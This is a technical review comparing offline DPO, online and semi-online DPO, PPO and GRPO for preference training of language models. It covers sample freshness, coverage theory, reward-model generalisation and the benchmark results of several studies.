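The strongest results for assigning credit more finely come from longer tasks. Truong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to plan, call tools such as web search, and answer over several turns. The current policy made four attempts at each question, and the best and worst became a pair for online DPO. They added a second DPO loss on pairs of similar steps, one from each of these two attempts. The final version also gave easy pairs less weight. Flow-GRPO, a GRPO method for multi-turn tasks, gives every step in an attempt the same final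 reward. The table shows accuracy in percent on two question-answering sets that require search, a set of general assistant tasks (GAIA) and the AIME 2024 competition.

| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 60.0 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| Flow-GRPO | 69.6 | 77.2 | 33.1 | 40.0 |
| DPO on whole attempts | 61.6 | 61.5 | 21.3 | 30.0 |
| DPO on whole attempts and steps | 76.0 | 76.0 | 36.2 | 43.3 |
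| The same, with less weight on easy pairs | 81.6 | 81.5 | 41.7 | 50.0 |

DPO on whole attempts trailed Flow-GRPO by 8 to 16 points, even though the theorem in the same paper gives both the same pair differences. The fading of DPO's weight as margins grow is an unlikely cause, because with $\beta=0.001$ the weight barely changes until margins reach the hundreds. The choice of pairs is a more likely cause. DPO used two of the four attempts, and the score used to rank them subtracted penalties of at most 0.05 each for tool calls and length. If all four attempts were wrong, the rule as stated would still form a pair, and DPO would favor the shorter wrong attempt over the longer one about as strongly as it favors a right answer over a wrong one. GRPO would skip that question if its reward depended only on correctness.

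Adding the step-level pairs raised accuracy by 13 to 15 points on all four benchmarks. This is good evidence that assigning credit to steps within an attempt matters when attempts are long, and it shows that DPO can do this without a value function. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the gain is four more correct answers. Flow-GRPO received no step-level signal in this comparison, so DPO's final lead over it may come more from the finer credit than from the DPO loss.

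## How the age and source of training responses affect results

When both losses are computed on responses from the current policy, their updates differ mainly in how they weight pairs and prompts. Offline DPO trains on stored pairs, and much of the theoretical case against it concerns responses that appear in none of those pairs.

### Responses that no pair contains

Xu and colleagues make this case with one prompt and three possible responses. The reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and never produces $y_3$. The dataset holds a single comparison, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

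$$L=\log\Big(1+\big(\tfrac{b}{a}\big)^{\beta}\Big).$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b=0$, whatever the value of $a$. A policy that always answers $y_1$ achieves this, but so does one that answers $y_1$ 10% of the time and $y_3$ 90% of the time, although nobody has judged $y_3$. PPO cannot end up with the second policy if the reference model never produces $y_3$, because PPO's KL penalty applies to the policy's own responses and becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that the reference model never produces.

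The example completes the proof of the paper's Theorem 4.1, which states that the policies PPO can find are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss. The rest of the proof reuses the derivation of DPO. If a reward model fits the comparisons as well as possible, putting its best policy into the DPO loss gives the reward model's own loss, which is already minimal. Every PPO solution therefore also minimizes the DPO loss, including solutions that exploit errors in the reward model.

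The separation requires the reference model to give $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero, but a language model gives every response some probability. Suppose the reference model gives $y_3$ probability 0.001 and $\beta$ is 0.1. PPO would also favor $y_3$ over $y_1$ by nine to one if its reward model scored $y_3$ just 0.84 higher than $y_1$. A reward model trained on the single comparison could easily make that error, because nothing in the data constrains its score for $y_3$.

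The counterexample also does not show whether training would reach the bad policy. If each response had its own adjustable score, DPO's gradient would raise the score of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ by the same amount and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged, so the probability of $y_3$ would shrink. That probability can rise only because responses share a network's parameters. Xu and colleagues observed such a rise in a small test with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO increased the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the data. The reward model in the same test also overrated some missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probability low.

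Sampling from the policy would expose the error. If the policy answers $y_3$ 90% of the time and $y_1$ 10% of the time, 18% of sampled pairs contain one of each. A scorer that prefers $y_1$ would mark $y_3$ as the rejected response in these pairs. With $y_3$'s reference probability of 0.001, the log-ratio margin of such a pair is −8.4, and DPO gives it a weight of 0.070, compared with 0.05 at a margin of 0. In a real run, the correction would start much earlier, once $y_3$ began to appear in samples. But if the scorer overrates $y_3$, fresh pairs will reinforce the error.

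### Coverage theory

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that Xu's construction requires arbitrarily large errors in DPO's implied reward and noise-free preferences. They prove that DPO can fail even without these assumptions. Suppose the implied reward is too low by only 0.01 on both $y_1$ and $y_2$. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy gives each of them $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90.5%, of its correct probability. Probabilities must sum to one, so the missing 9.5% goes to $y_3$, and the KL divergence from the reference model is again infinite.

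Their general result uses *coverage*, the extent to which the reference model already produces what other policies might produce. Global coverage with constant $C$ means that no policy gives any response more than $C$ times its probability under the reference model. If this holds, DPO comes within the order of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the best value of the KL-penalized objective, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of its implied reward on the reference model's responses. Online reinforcement learning has a similar bound with a smaller constant, because the coverage condition applies only to policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, that KL limit is $2R/\beta$.

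These bounds explain why offline training can do worse but are little help in estimating how much worse. If the reference model gives a 100-token response an average probability of 0.5 per token, a policy that always writes this response gives it a probability $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times as high as the reference model does. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the constant for online methods can be huge too. They leave methods that label fresh responses to future work, so their theorems do not cover online DPO.

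Even when the data lack *coverage* of a response, DPO can change that response's probability if the model shares parameters between responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, says that good responses outside the dataset get no gradient signal, which is wrong for such models. In an example from Song and colleagues, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and start with equal probabilities. If the data contain only a comparison that the second response won against the first, DPO shifts weight from the first feature to the second. The first response's score falls, the second's stays the same and the third's rises. Once the third response's score is 2 higher than the first's, the probabilities are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. DPO has made both responses in the data less likely and moved probability to one it never trained on. This is useful generalization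 if the third response is the best one, but if it is bad, the result is the failure that Xu and colleagues describe. The stored pairs contain no information about which is the case.

Song and colleagues also developed a partial remedy, HyPO, which keeps DPO's stored pairs but adds a KL penalty on unlabeled responses sampled from the current policy. On TL;DR, a task of summarizing Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO had a win rate of 44.4% as judged by GPT-4. HyPO raised this to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. Song and colleagues report that PPO still did better on summarization. Fresh responses therefore help somewhat even without labels, because they can be used to detect where the policy has drifted.

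### The same loss with fresh and stored responses

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) kept the loss fixed and varied the sampling. They used identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO whose loss is $(\beta h-\tfrac12)^2$ for a pair with log-ratio margin $h$. This loss pulls every margin towards $1/(2\beta)$, which was 5 in their main configuration, whereas DPO keeps pushing margins up.

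Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, trained on human comparisons, in place of human judges. They relabeled four public datasets with it, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and users' comparisons of chatbots on the site Chatbot Arena. In the offline runs, they trained 770-million-parameter policies directly on the relabeled pairs. In the online runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same pairs and used it to label pairs sampled from the current policy. They measured how often the golden model preferred each policy's responses to those of a fixed, strong policy. The policies first improved and then got worse as training moved them away from the starting model, so Tang and colleagues compared them at equal KL divergence from it.

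Online training generally won more often than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its best policies beat the best offline ones on all four datasets. The lead was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two. Better labels or more tuning cannot explain the lead, because the offline runs had both. Their labels came straight from the judge, while the online policies learned from a smaller and less accurate imitation of the judge. Tang and colleagues also varied the learning rate, $\beta$ and training length for the offline runs, but used one configuration online.

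They then saved every pair from an online run, with its label, and replayed the pairs to a new policy. Replaying them in the original order reproduces the online run, since the policy starts from the same weights and receives the same data. Replaying them in random order removed most of the benefit of online training. The shuffled runs did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where they came much closer to online training. The responses, labels and loss were the same, so the difference must come from when the policy encountered each pair.

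This is strong evidence that timing matters, but besides making data old, shuffling also moves responses that the online policy wrote only late in training to earlier steps. An early policy therefore trains on pairs it would hardly ever produce. In ordinary semi-online training, all responses come from earlier versions of the policy.

Training offline on better responses did not close the gap with online training either. Tang and colleagues used the final online policy to write both responses in every pair and the golden model to label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly, although the policy that wrote them had a very high win rate. A likely reason is that the loss only contrasts one good response with another and gives no direct signal that both are better than what the starting model writes.

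Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Responses from the online policy at steps 800 and 4,000 differed clearly in quality, but training on pairs of them brought little improvement. Pairing the starting model's responses with those from step 800 worked about as well as the original data. The original data were also close to the starting model, because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned it on both responses from every pair. Pairs close to the starting model resemble what online training would produce in its first steps.

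The policies' accuracy at ranking stored responses poorly predicted the quality of the responses they generated. Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the stored pairs correctly, while online policies did no better than chance but generated better responses. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate. Both kinds of training also made the winning responses in the dataset less likely, and offline training reduced their likelihood more. A falling loss on stored pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model is improving.

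Part of the sensitivity to timing comes from the contrastive loss. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a best-of-2 loss, which imitates the better response in each pair. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on most of the datasets, but shuffled replay matched online training. Model size mattered too. As policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters, shuffled replay came closer to online training on two of three tasks. The gap between online training and training on the original offline data shrank more slowly.

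Tang and colleagues found that a DPO-like loss does better with fresh responses. They did not include PPO, because its loss assumes on-policy samples and is hard to run offline, so their experiments do not show whether a DPO-like loss with fresh responses matches PPO.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) also studied sampling and contrastive losses in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. Song and colleagues summarize their findings as showing that combining the two works best in practice. Tang and colleagues note that, in the same work, fresh sampling brings no clear gain when the highest-reward responses already lie within the offline data. This fits the coverage argument, since sampling then has little left to find.

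### How stale responses can be

Exact on-policy training is slow because the generator has to wait for each update and the trainer has to wait for the slowest response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that recent language model results therefore tend to fall slightly outside on-policy theory. Tang and colleagues tested how much this matters by shuffling the online data to different degrees. Performance stayed about the same under light shuffling and dropped only when the data was substantially mixed.

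Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, tested how well different losses work on old samples. In their main test, the generator wrote $N$ batches at a time, and the trainer then made one update per batch. The last batch was therefore $N-1$ updates old when the policy trained on it, much as in semi-online DPO with $s=N$. They trained a 410-million-parameter model on TL;DR for 256 updates, so with $N=64$ the policy wrote new responses only four times. They scored the model with a separate 6.7-billion-parameter reward model.

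PPO did best with $N=1$ and almost as well with $N=2$, then got gradually worse as $N$ increased. Its win rate at a given KL divergence was the same for every $N$, so old samples slowed its progress without changing the trade-off between quality and drift. Longer training might therefore recover some of the loss, but Noukhovitch and colleagues did not test this because they gave every setting the same number of updates.

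PPO performed best when all samples were fresh ($N=1$), but online DPO degraded much less with older samples than PPO or RLOO, a policy-gradient method without a value function. At $N=4$, online DPO reached a higher win rate than both at a lower KL divergence, and at $N=64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. PPO's lead at $N=1$ is direct evidence against full parity, but it comes from one small model on one summarization task.

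Online DPO also sampled two responses per prompt, while PPO sampled one. To check whether the extra sample explained the difference, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a best-of-2 baseline, which sampled two responses but imitated only the better one. It tolerated old data poorly, which suggests that contrasting the two responses helps. One plausible reason is that imitation always makes the better old response more likely, even if the current policy writes better ones. DPO only raises the better response's probability relative to the worse one's, and it gives a pair less weight as the policy learns to separate the two.

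Tang and colleagues found that shuffling did not hurt best-of-2, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. But unlike data from a lagging generator, shuffled replay includes good responses from later in training, which an early policy can benefit from imitating.

Larger policies also lost less performance when trained on old samples. With 2.8 billion parameters, online DPO at $N=64$ came close to its best result, whereas the 410-million-parameter model fell well short at $N=16$ and $N=32$. Using a larger reward model did not have this effect. When Noukhovitch and colleagues ran generation and training in parallel, with samples one update old, online DPO matched the synchronous version at all three model sizes they tried. They also report equal performance for an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. Lanchantin and colleagues similarly found that semi-online DPO performs close to online DPO.

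Developers can also adapt policy-gradient methods to older samples. The usual correction weights each sample by a probability ratio like PPO's, taken over the whole response. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the response gets a weight of about 145. In a batch with seven other responses of weight 1, it dominates the update. The batch's *effective sample size* is then about 1.1, meaning that its eight samples carry about as much information as 1.1 equally weighted ones. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicts noisy updates in GRPO and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. They lower the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and use a baseline designed for old data, and they report stable training with samples 128 steps old.

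Other recent methods drop the on-policy requirement more fully. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports results equal to or better than GRPO's on competition mathematics and code, with fewer samples. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* trains on stored past samples, using an objective meant for off-policy data, and reports gains over online DPO and Dr. GRPO. DPO's tolerance of old samples is therefore an advantage over standard PPO and GRPO, but other methods now share it.

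### Stored data with a moving reference model

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, dispute that good results require fresh responses. They aligned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, GRPO and KTO, a loss that takes single responses marked good or bad. Offline runs used stored responses from other models. Online runs sampled the policy's own responses to the same prompts, and the same reward model scored both sets. This removes a complication in Tang and colleagues' experiments, where the online and offline data had different labelers. Online training still produced win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 that were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those from offline training.

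Liu and colleagues eliminated the gap by making two changes to offline training. Every $k$ steps, they replaced the reference model with the policy from one step earlier. They also limited each token's probability ratio between policy and reference to the range from 0.22 to 4.48 before computing the loss, so tokens outside the range contributed no gradient. Most of the gain came from updating the reference model, and the rest came from limiting the ratios. The same changes improved online training only slightly.

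Liu and colleagues explain this with prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. They argue that clipping imitates these misjudgments and so produces models that people value more. But they take the shape of the probability distortion from experiments with money, and their own experiments never measure how people perceive a model's outputs. For DPO, a more mechanical explanation is that the moving reference model keeps the weights on pairs from fading, while the ratio limit restrains individual tokens, which DPO does not otherwise do. This explanation is incomplete too, because setting the reference model equal to the policy gave worse results than keeping it one step behind.

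The stored data were also more like the model's own output than "offline" implies. Liu and colleagues divided them into quarters by average token log-probability under the starting model. Training on the lowest quarter, with averages from −1.03 to −0.36, gave significantly worse results. In the other three quarters, the geometric mean of the token probabilities was at least about 70%. The worse results from the lowest quarter agree with Tang and colleagues' finding that responses near the starting model work best. Liu and colleagues stress that their method does not make arbitrary offline data good enough.

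On mathematics, *Humanline* tested only GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that sampled 64 steps' worth of data at once did significantly worse than one that sampled at every step. With the two changes, both reached 59.3% accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Updating the reference model at every step made the reward collapse, so it was updated every 12 to 24 steps instead. *Humanline* is therefore good evidence that suitable stored pairs can be enough for DPO on instruction following. For mathematics, it shows the weaker result that the policy's own samples can be fairly old.

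### What repeated sampling does to the optimum

Fresh sampling can also change which policy the loss favors. IPO's optimal policy, unlike DPO's, depends on how responses are sampled even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* uses the fact that IPO's optimal policy reweights the reference model by each response's average win rate against the sampled responses, which can change when different responses are sampled.

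Suppose response A beats B and C 51% of the time each, while B beats C 99% of the time. If all three are equally common in the data, A wins 50.7% of its comparisons (counting a comparison with itself as a tie) and B wins 66%, so IPO favors B even though A beats both B and C. If C makes up only 1% of the samples and A and B share the rest equally, the averages are 50.5% for A and 50.0% for B, so IPO favors A. The paper proves that no fixed sampling distribution puts a response that beats every other one first for every set of preferences, but that a suitable distribution exists for each set. A policy that already avoids bad responses will tend to supply more useful responses to compare against.

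Repeating the process can undo this benefit. The paper studies rounds in which a share $\lambda$ of the samples comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source, while the reference model moves partway towards the current policy after each round. If preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the policy may keep shifting towards whichever response beats its current most likely one and never settle. With a fixed reference model, samples only from the current policy and $\beta=0.1$, this happens if each response beats the next 75% of the time. At 60%, the policy settles on equal probabilities. In the 75% case, taking half of the samples from the fixed source removes the instability around that equilibrium, so a mixture is more stable here than fully fresh data.

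This failure can occur only when the judge's preferences can be cyclic, as with a group of people or a language model that compares responses in pairs. It cannot occur when online DPO ranks responses by a single reward model's scores or by a verifier, because scores always put responses in a consistent order.

The paper proves that when preferences are consistent and the reference model is reset to the current policy after every round, nearly all probability eventually goes to the top-ranked response. An anchor to the original model prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still become very concentrated if the updates are large and most of the samples are fresh. PPO with the same resets would concentrate in the same way, because solving the KL-penalized objective exactly with a fixed reward $r$ and resetting the reference model each round would, after $t$ rounds, give the starting model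 reweighted by $e^{tr/\beta}$.

The theorems assume that each round of training reaches its optimum, so they are more relevant to iterative training with long rounds than to online DPO, where new samples arrive after every small update. The paper reports similar behavior for DPO. Its experiments apply the update formulas to sets of four responses, with preferences constructed from human ratings, and do not train a language model. Oscillation and collapse both appeared in these simulations and became more severe with larger updates and a faster-moving reference model.

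## How much comes from the reward model or verifier

Besides fresh responses, PPO and online DPO have a scorer that offline DPO lacks, and this may explain part of their advantage.

A verifier adds information, because each check of a new answer produces a label that the original dataset did not contain. The benefit of a learned reward model is harder to explain, since it usually learns from the same comparisons that offline DPO would use.

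### Why a reward model should not help

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, base the puzzle on the data-processing inequality. Under this theorem of information theory, processing a dataset cannot increase the information it carries about its source, which here is human preference. The reward model is a processed version of the human comparisons, and the policy's own samples contain no human judgment. Two-stage training, which fits a reward model and then optimizes a policy against it, therefore has no more information about what people want than offline DPO does.

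They also prove that the two approaches reach the same optimum under these assumptions:

- The reward model and the policy can express the same rewards. Every policy defines an *implicit reward*, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the reward model must be able to represent exactly the rewards that some policy defines.
- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.
- The network can represent the policies that fit the comparisons best among all possible distributions. The theorem needs this assumption, known as *realizability*, only when the objective includes a reference model.

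The proof is short. The reward model and DPO maximize the same Bradley–Terry likelihood over the same set of functions, so both arrive at the reward $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi_{\text{DPO}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Reinforcement learning then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{DPO}}],$$

and the solution is $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ itself.

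This holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage. Xu and colleagues give an example of a DPO solution that PPO cannot reach, but it does not contradict this because it requires a response with exactly zero probability under the reference model.

### The summarization experiments

To find out where the theory fails, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models on the TL;DR summarization task. Both arms of the experiment used the DPO loss with the same hyperparameters. The reward model started from the same supervised checkpoint as the policy, had one extra linear layer, and was trained on the same set of about 93,000 comparisons. In the arm they call online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates (in percent) against human-written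 summaries, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2 | – |
| DPO on new pairs from the supervised model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Offline DPO, then DPO on new pairs from the resulting model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Training on new pairs, none of which people had judged, raised the win rate by about six points over offline DPO with the same starting model and number of updates.

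"Online" is used loosely here, because Swamy and colleagues sampled all the responses in one batch before training began. Lanchantin and colleagues would call the fourth row of the table offline DPO on the model's own responses, and the last row a single round of iterative DPO. The six-point gain therefore cannot come from sampling new responses during training. It could come from using the starting model's own responses, since the human comparisons covered summaries from various other policies, or from having the reward model pick the best and worst of 25 responses.

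Another experiment helps separate these two causes. Swamy and colleagues built a new preference dataset from pairs of responses generated by the supervised model and labeled by GPT-4o. They trained one policy directly on this dataset and another on fresh samples from the same supervised model, ranked by a reward model trained on the GPT-4o labels. The two policies performed about equally well, so the reward model's labels brought no clear benefit when both sets of responses came from the same source. However, when the offline DPO policy generated the next set of responses, ranking them with the reward model improved the policy further. This suggests that the reward model helps mainly by extending the labels to responses outside the stored pairs, although a cleaner test would also have relabeled the original human-judged pairs.

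Every arm used the DPO loss, so these gains required neither a policy gradient nor a value function. Methods other than PPO and GRPO can therefore benefit from having a scorer rate new responses. The experiments didn't test whether PPO would have gained more, because none of the runs used it.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that judging a response is easier than producing one. They give the example of a maze, where you can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce good routes you have to know the best direction at every junction.

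A language model faces a similar problem at every token. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, write out what the optimal policy has to represent. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by $e^{q^*/\beta}$, where

$$q^*(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

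The expectation is over all the ways the reference model might complete the response. For a mathematics problem, a reward model could in principle just check the final answer, while the policy has to predict, from the first token on, which continuations are likely to lead to a correct answer.

The hypothesis is that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. If so, a reward model trained on limited data finds a fairly simple reward, and the second stage only has to consider policies that are optimal for such rewards, while offline DPO has to search through all policies. This is consistent with the information-theoretic argument, because the comparisons contain the same information in both cases, but the two-stage method needs fewer of them to make use of it.

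Several results fit this account. Explicit reward models predicted held-out comparisons better than DPO's implicit reward, even when both were trained from the same checkpoint on the same data. They were also better at picking the best of several sampled summaries, including samples from the DPO policy. Tang and colleagues' finding that ranking accuracy is a poor predictor of a policy's own output is compatible with this, since the models here were used only to judge outputs. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

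Swamy and colleagues then designed two tasks in which writing a summary should be hardly harder than judging one. In the first, the summaries were two words long, and a round of online DPO improved the offline DPO policy by at most about one point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. Judging by this standard requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy could still improve.

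The results of both tests have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so the stored pairs cover more of what the policy might write, and coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has to predict the wording of a reference summary it isn't shown. It is probably a poor scorer, and training on a poor scorer's labels should help little under any theory.

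The evidence on data size is also inconclusive. If the two-stage method only saves data, its advantage should vanish with enough comparisons. The first version of the paper reports a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points at every fraction of the dataset tested, which is larger than the gap in the table above. Swamy and colleagues respond that even the full dataset is probably much too small for the gap to close. They may be right, but the prediction remains untested.

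The hypothesis also cannot replace the explanation based on fresh responses. Swamy and colleagues argue that extra samples give no computational benefit, because nearly tripling the number of training prompts hardly changed the win rate. This shows that more responses of the same age add little, but newer responses could still help. A simpler reward also cannot explain why most of the benefit of online training disappeared when Tang and colleagues trained on the same pairs and labels in shuffled order.

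### How well DPO's implicit reward generalizes

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found, as Swamy and colleagues report, that DPO's implicit reward is worse than an explicit reward model at judging responses unlike the training data. A separate scorer may therefore help. Researchers disagree about why the implicit reward does worse.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, reject the explanation that an implicit reward model has to learn to generate good responses before it can recognize them. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, and a policy raises the probability of every correct answer relative to every wrong one by a factor of about 148. With $\beta=0.1$, its implicit reward is then 0.5 higher for every correct answer than for every wrong one. The policy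 therefore ranks all correct answers above all wrong ones, but it still solves the problem only about once in seven million attempts. It is also the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective for a reward of 0.5 per correct answer, so PPO would solve the problem no more often if it reached that optimum.

Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every vertex of a graph exactly once. Such routes are easy to check, but computer scientists widely believe that they are hard to find. They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to tell valid cycles from invalid ones. On new graphs, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward model 98.0%, but the policy used to compute the implicit reward generated no valid cycles.

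This result also counts against the hypothesis of Swamy and colleagues. The difference between judging and generating is about as large in this task as in any, so under the hypothesis the implicit reward should have generalized worse, but it did not. Still, both models scored close to perfect, which leaves little room for a difference, and the hypothesis is about how many examples each model needs.

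Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness to reliance on particular tokens. An explicit reward model scores its internal representation of the whole response, and paraphrases tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward is a sum of token log-probabilities. If training makes "great" more likely at some position, "excellent" may become less likely there, because token probabilities sum to one. The implicit reward can therefore rise for a sentence and fall for its paraphrase.

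One study trained explicit and implicit reward models from six language models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, using UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged chat responses. The explicit reward models were more robust when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, but the implicit ones did as well or better when the test moved to mathematics or code.

This suggests that an explicit reward model can compensate for the weakness of online DPO's implicit reward. If the policy starts to use wording that the stored pairs lack, the reward model can still score the new responses fairly well. The DPO loss then trains the policy on the tokens it produces.

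### When the policy or the reward model is too limited

Swamy's theorem requires the reward model and the policy to be equally expressive. Shi and colleagues drop that requirement and ask which method finds the better policy given unlimited comparisons and exact optimization. They measure a policy's quality by the KL-penalized objective with the true reward. A model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters can represent its target.

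| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the best policy | RLHF and offline DPO are equal | Offline DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| Policy network cannot | RLHF is at least as good as offline and online DPO | Either can win. If both models can express the same rewards, RLHF equals offline DPO, and online DPO can beat both |

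In this theory, online DPO gets its labels from true human preferences, while RLHF uses a reward model it learned earlier. Online DPO beats RLHF in the bottom-right cell partly because it receives new human judgments. In practice, online DPO also depends on a learned reward model, so it loses this advantage.

The bottom-left cell is more relevant to online DPO and PPO with a shared scorer, since a reward model that can represent the true reward also learns it exactly here. Write $\Delta r$ for the true difference in reward between two responses and $\Delta\hat r$ for the difference in the policy's implicit rewards. On pairs sampled from the current policy, the gradient of the objective $V$ and the online DPO update are

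$$\nabla_\theta V=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta r-\Delta\hat r)\,(s(y)-s(y'))\big],\qquad g_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(\Delta r)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r))\,(s(y)-s(y'))\big],$$

if labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. For small differences, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, so the two updates are proportional. For large differences, it flattens. If the true gap is 6 and the policy's is 4, the DPO error is about 0.016. If the true gap is 1 and the policy's is −1, the DPO error is about 0.46, roughly 30 times as large, although both errors count equally in $\nabla_\theta V$.

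A flexible enough policy can reduce every error to zero, and the weighting of the errors then has no effect on the endpoint. A more limited policy can't remove every error, so DPO and the policy gradient can settle on different compromises, and only the policy gradient is designed to maximize the objective. Shi and colleagues prove that such a gap can remain even with PILAF, a sampling scheme that brings the online DPO update closer to the gradient of the objective, but the proof doesn't show how large the gap usually is.

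Their experiments agree with the theory but are small. They used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF clearly outperformed online DPO when they multiplied the reward by four, which widens the reward gaps between responses. It also did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers. This is some of the most direct evidence that policy gradients can outperform online DPO when the scorer is perfect, though freezing half the network is a severe limit that developers rarely impose.

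Shi and colleagues also give an example in which a reward model needs fewer examples than DPO. Each response has two tokens, and each token has $d$ features, but only $k$ of the first token's features affect the reward. A reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error of the order of $k\log d/n$ after $n$ comparisons. DPO's error is of the order of $d/n$, because the optimal policy's first-token probabilities also depend on which second tokens the reference model is likely to produce, so nearly all $d$ features matter. With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, the reward model's error is about a fourteenth of DPO's, ignoring constants.

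That fast rate requires an estimator that limits the number of features directly, which is hard to compute. The practical alternative is guaranteed only a rate of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The proof that DPO cannot beat $d/n$ applies once $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$, and at that size the practical estimator's guarantee is weaker than $d/n$. The theorem therefore does not establish an advantage for reward models as developers train them. In a test with 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, explicit reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward as data became scarcer, which is consistent with the general idea.

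### The size of the effect in an early comparison

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts each contributed. Scores were averaged over six categories covering 11 benchmarks, and the starting model, Tülu 2 13B (a fine-tuned Llama 2 model), scored 56.8.

| What changed | Comparison | Average score |
|---|---|---|
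| Preference data | DPO on the worst and the best of 14 datasets | 51.5 and 61.0 |
| Algorithm | DPO and PPO on the best dataset, UltraFeedback | 61.0 and 62.2 |
| Reward model | PPO with a 13B and a 70B reward model | 62.2 and 62.8 |
| Prompts | PPO with the 70B model, on UltraFeedback prompts and on a mixture with more mathematics and code | 62.8 and 62.4 |

Ivison and colleagues found that preference data mattered most by far. PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points across five datasets. It led by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. They repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B. They write that DPO did better, but in their results PPO scored 64.9 with an 8B reward model and 65.8 with a 70B one, against 64.1 for DPO.

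DPO was run only offline, so PPO's 0.7-point lead combines the effects of the loss, the responses and the scorer. It therefore can't be used to estimate how PPO would compare with online DPO.

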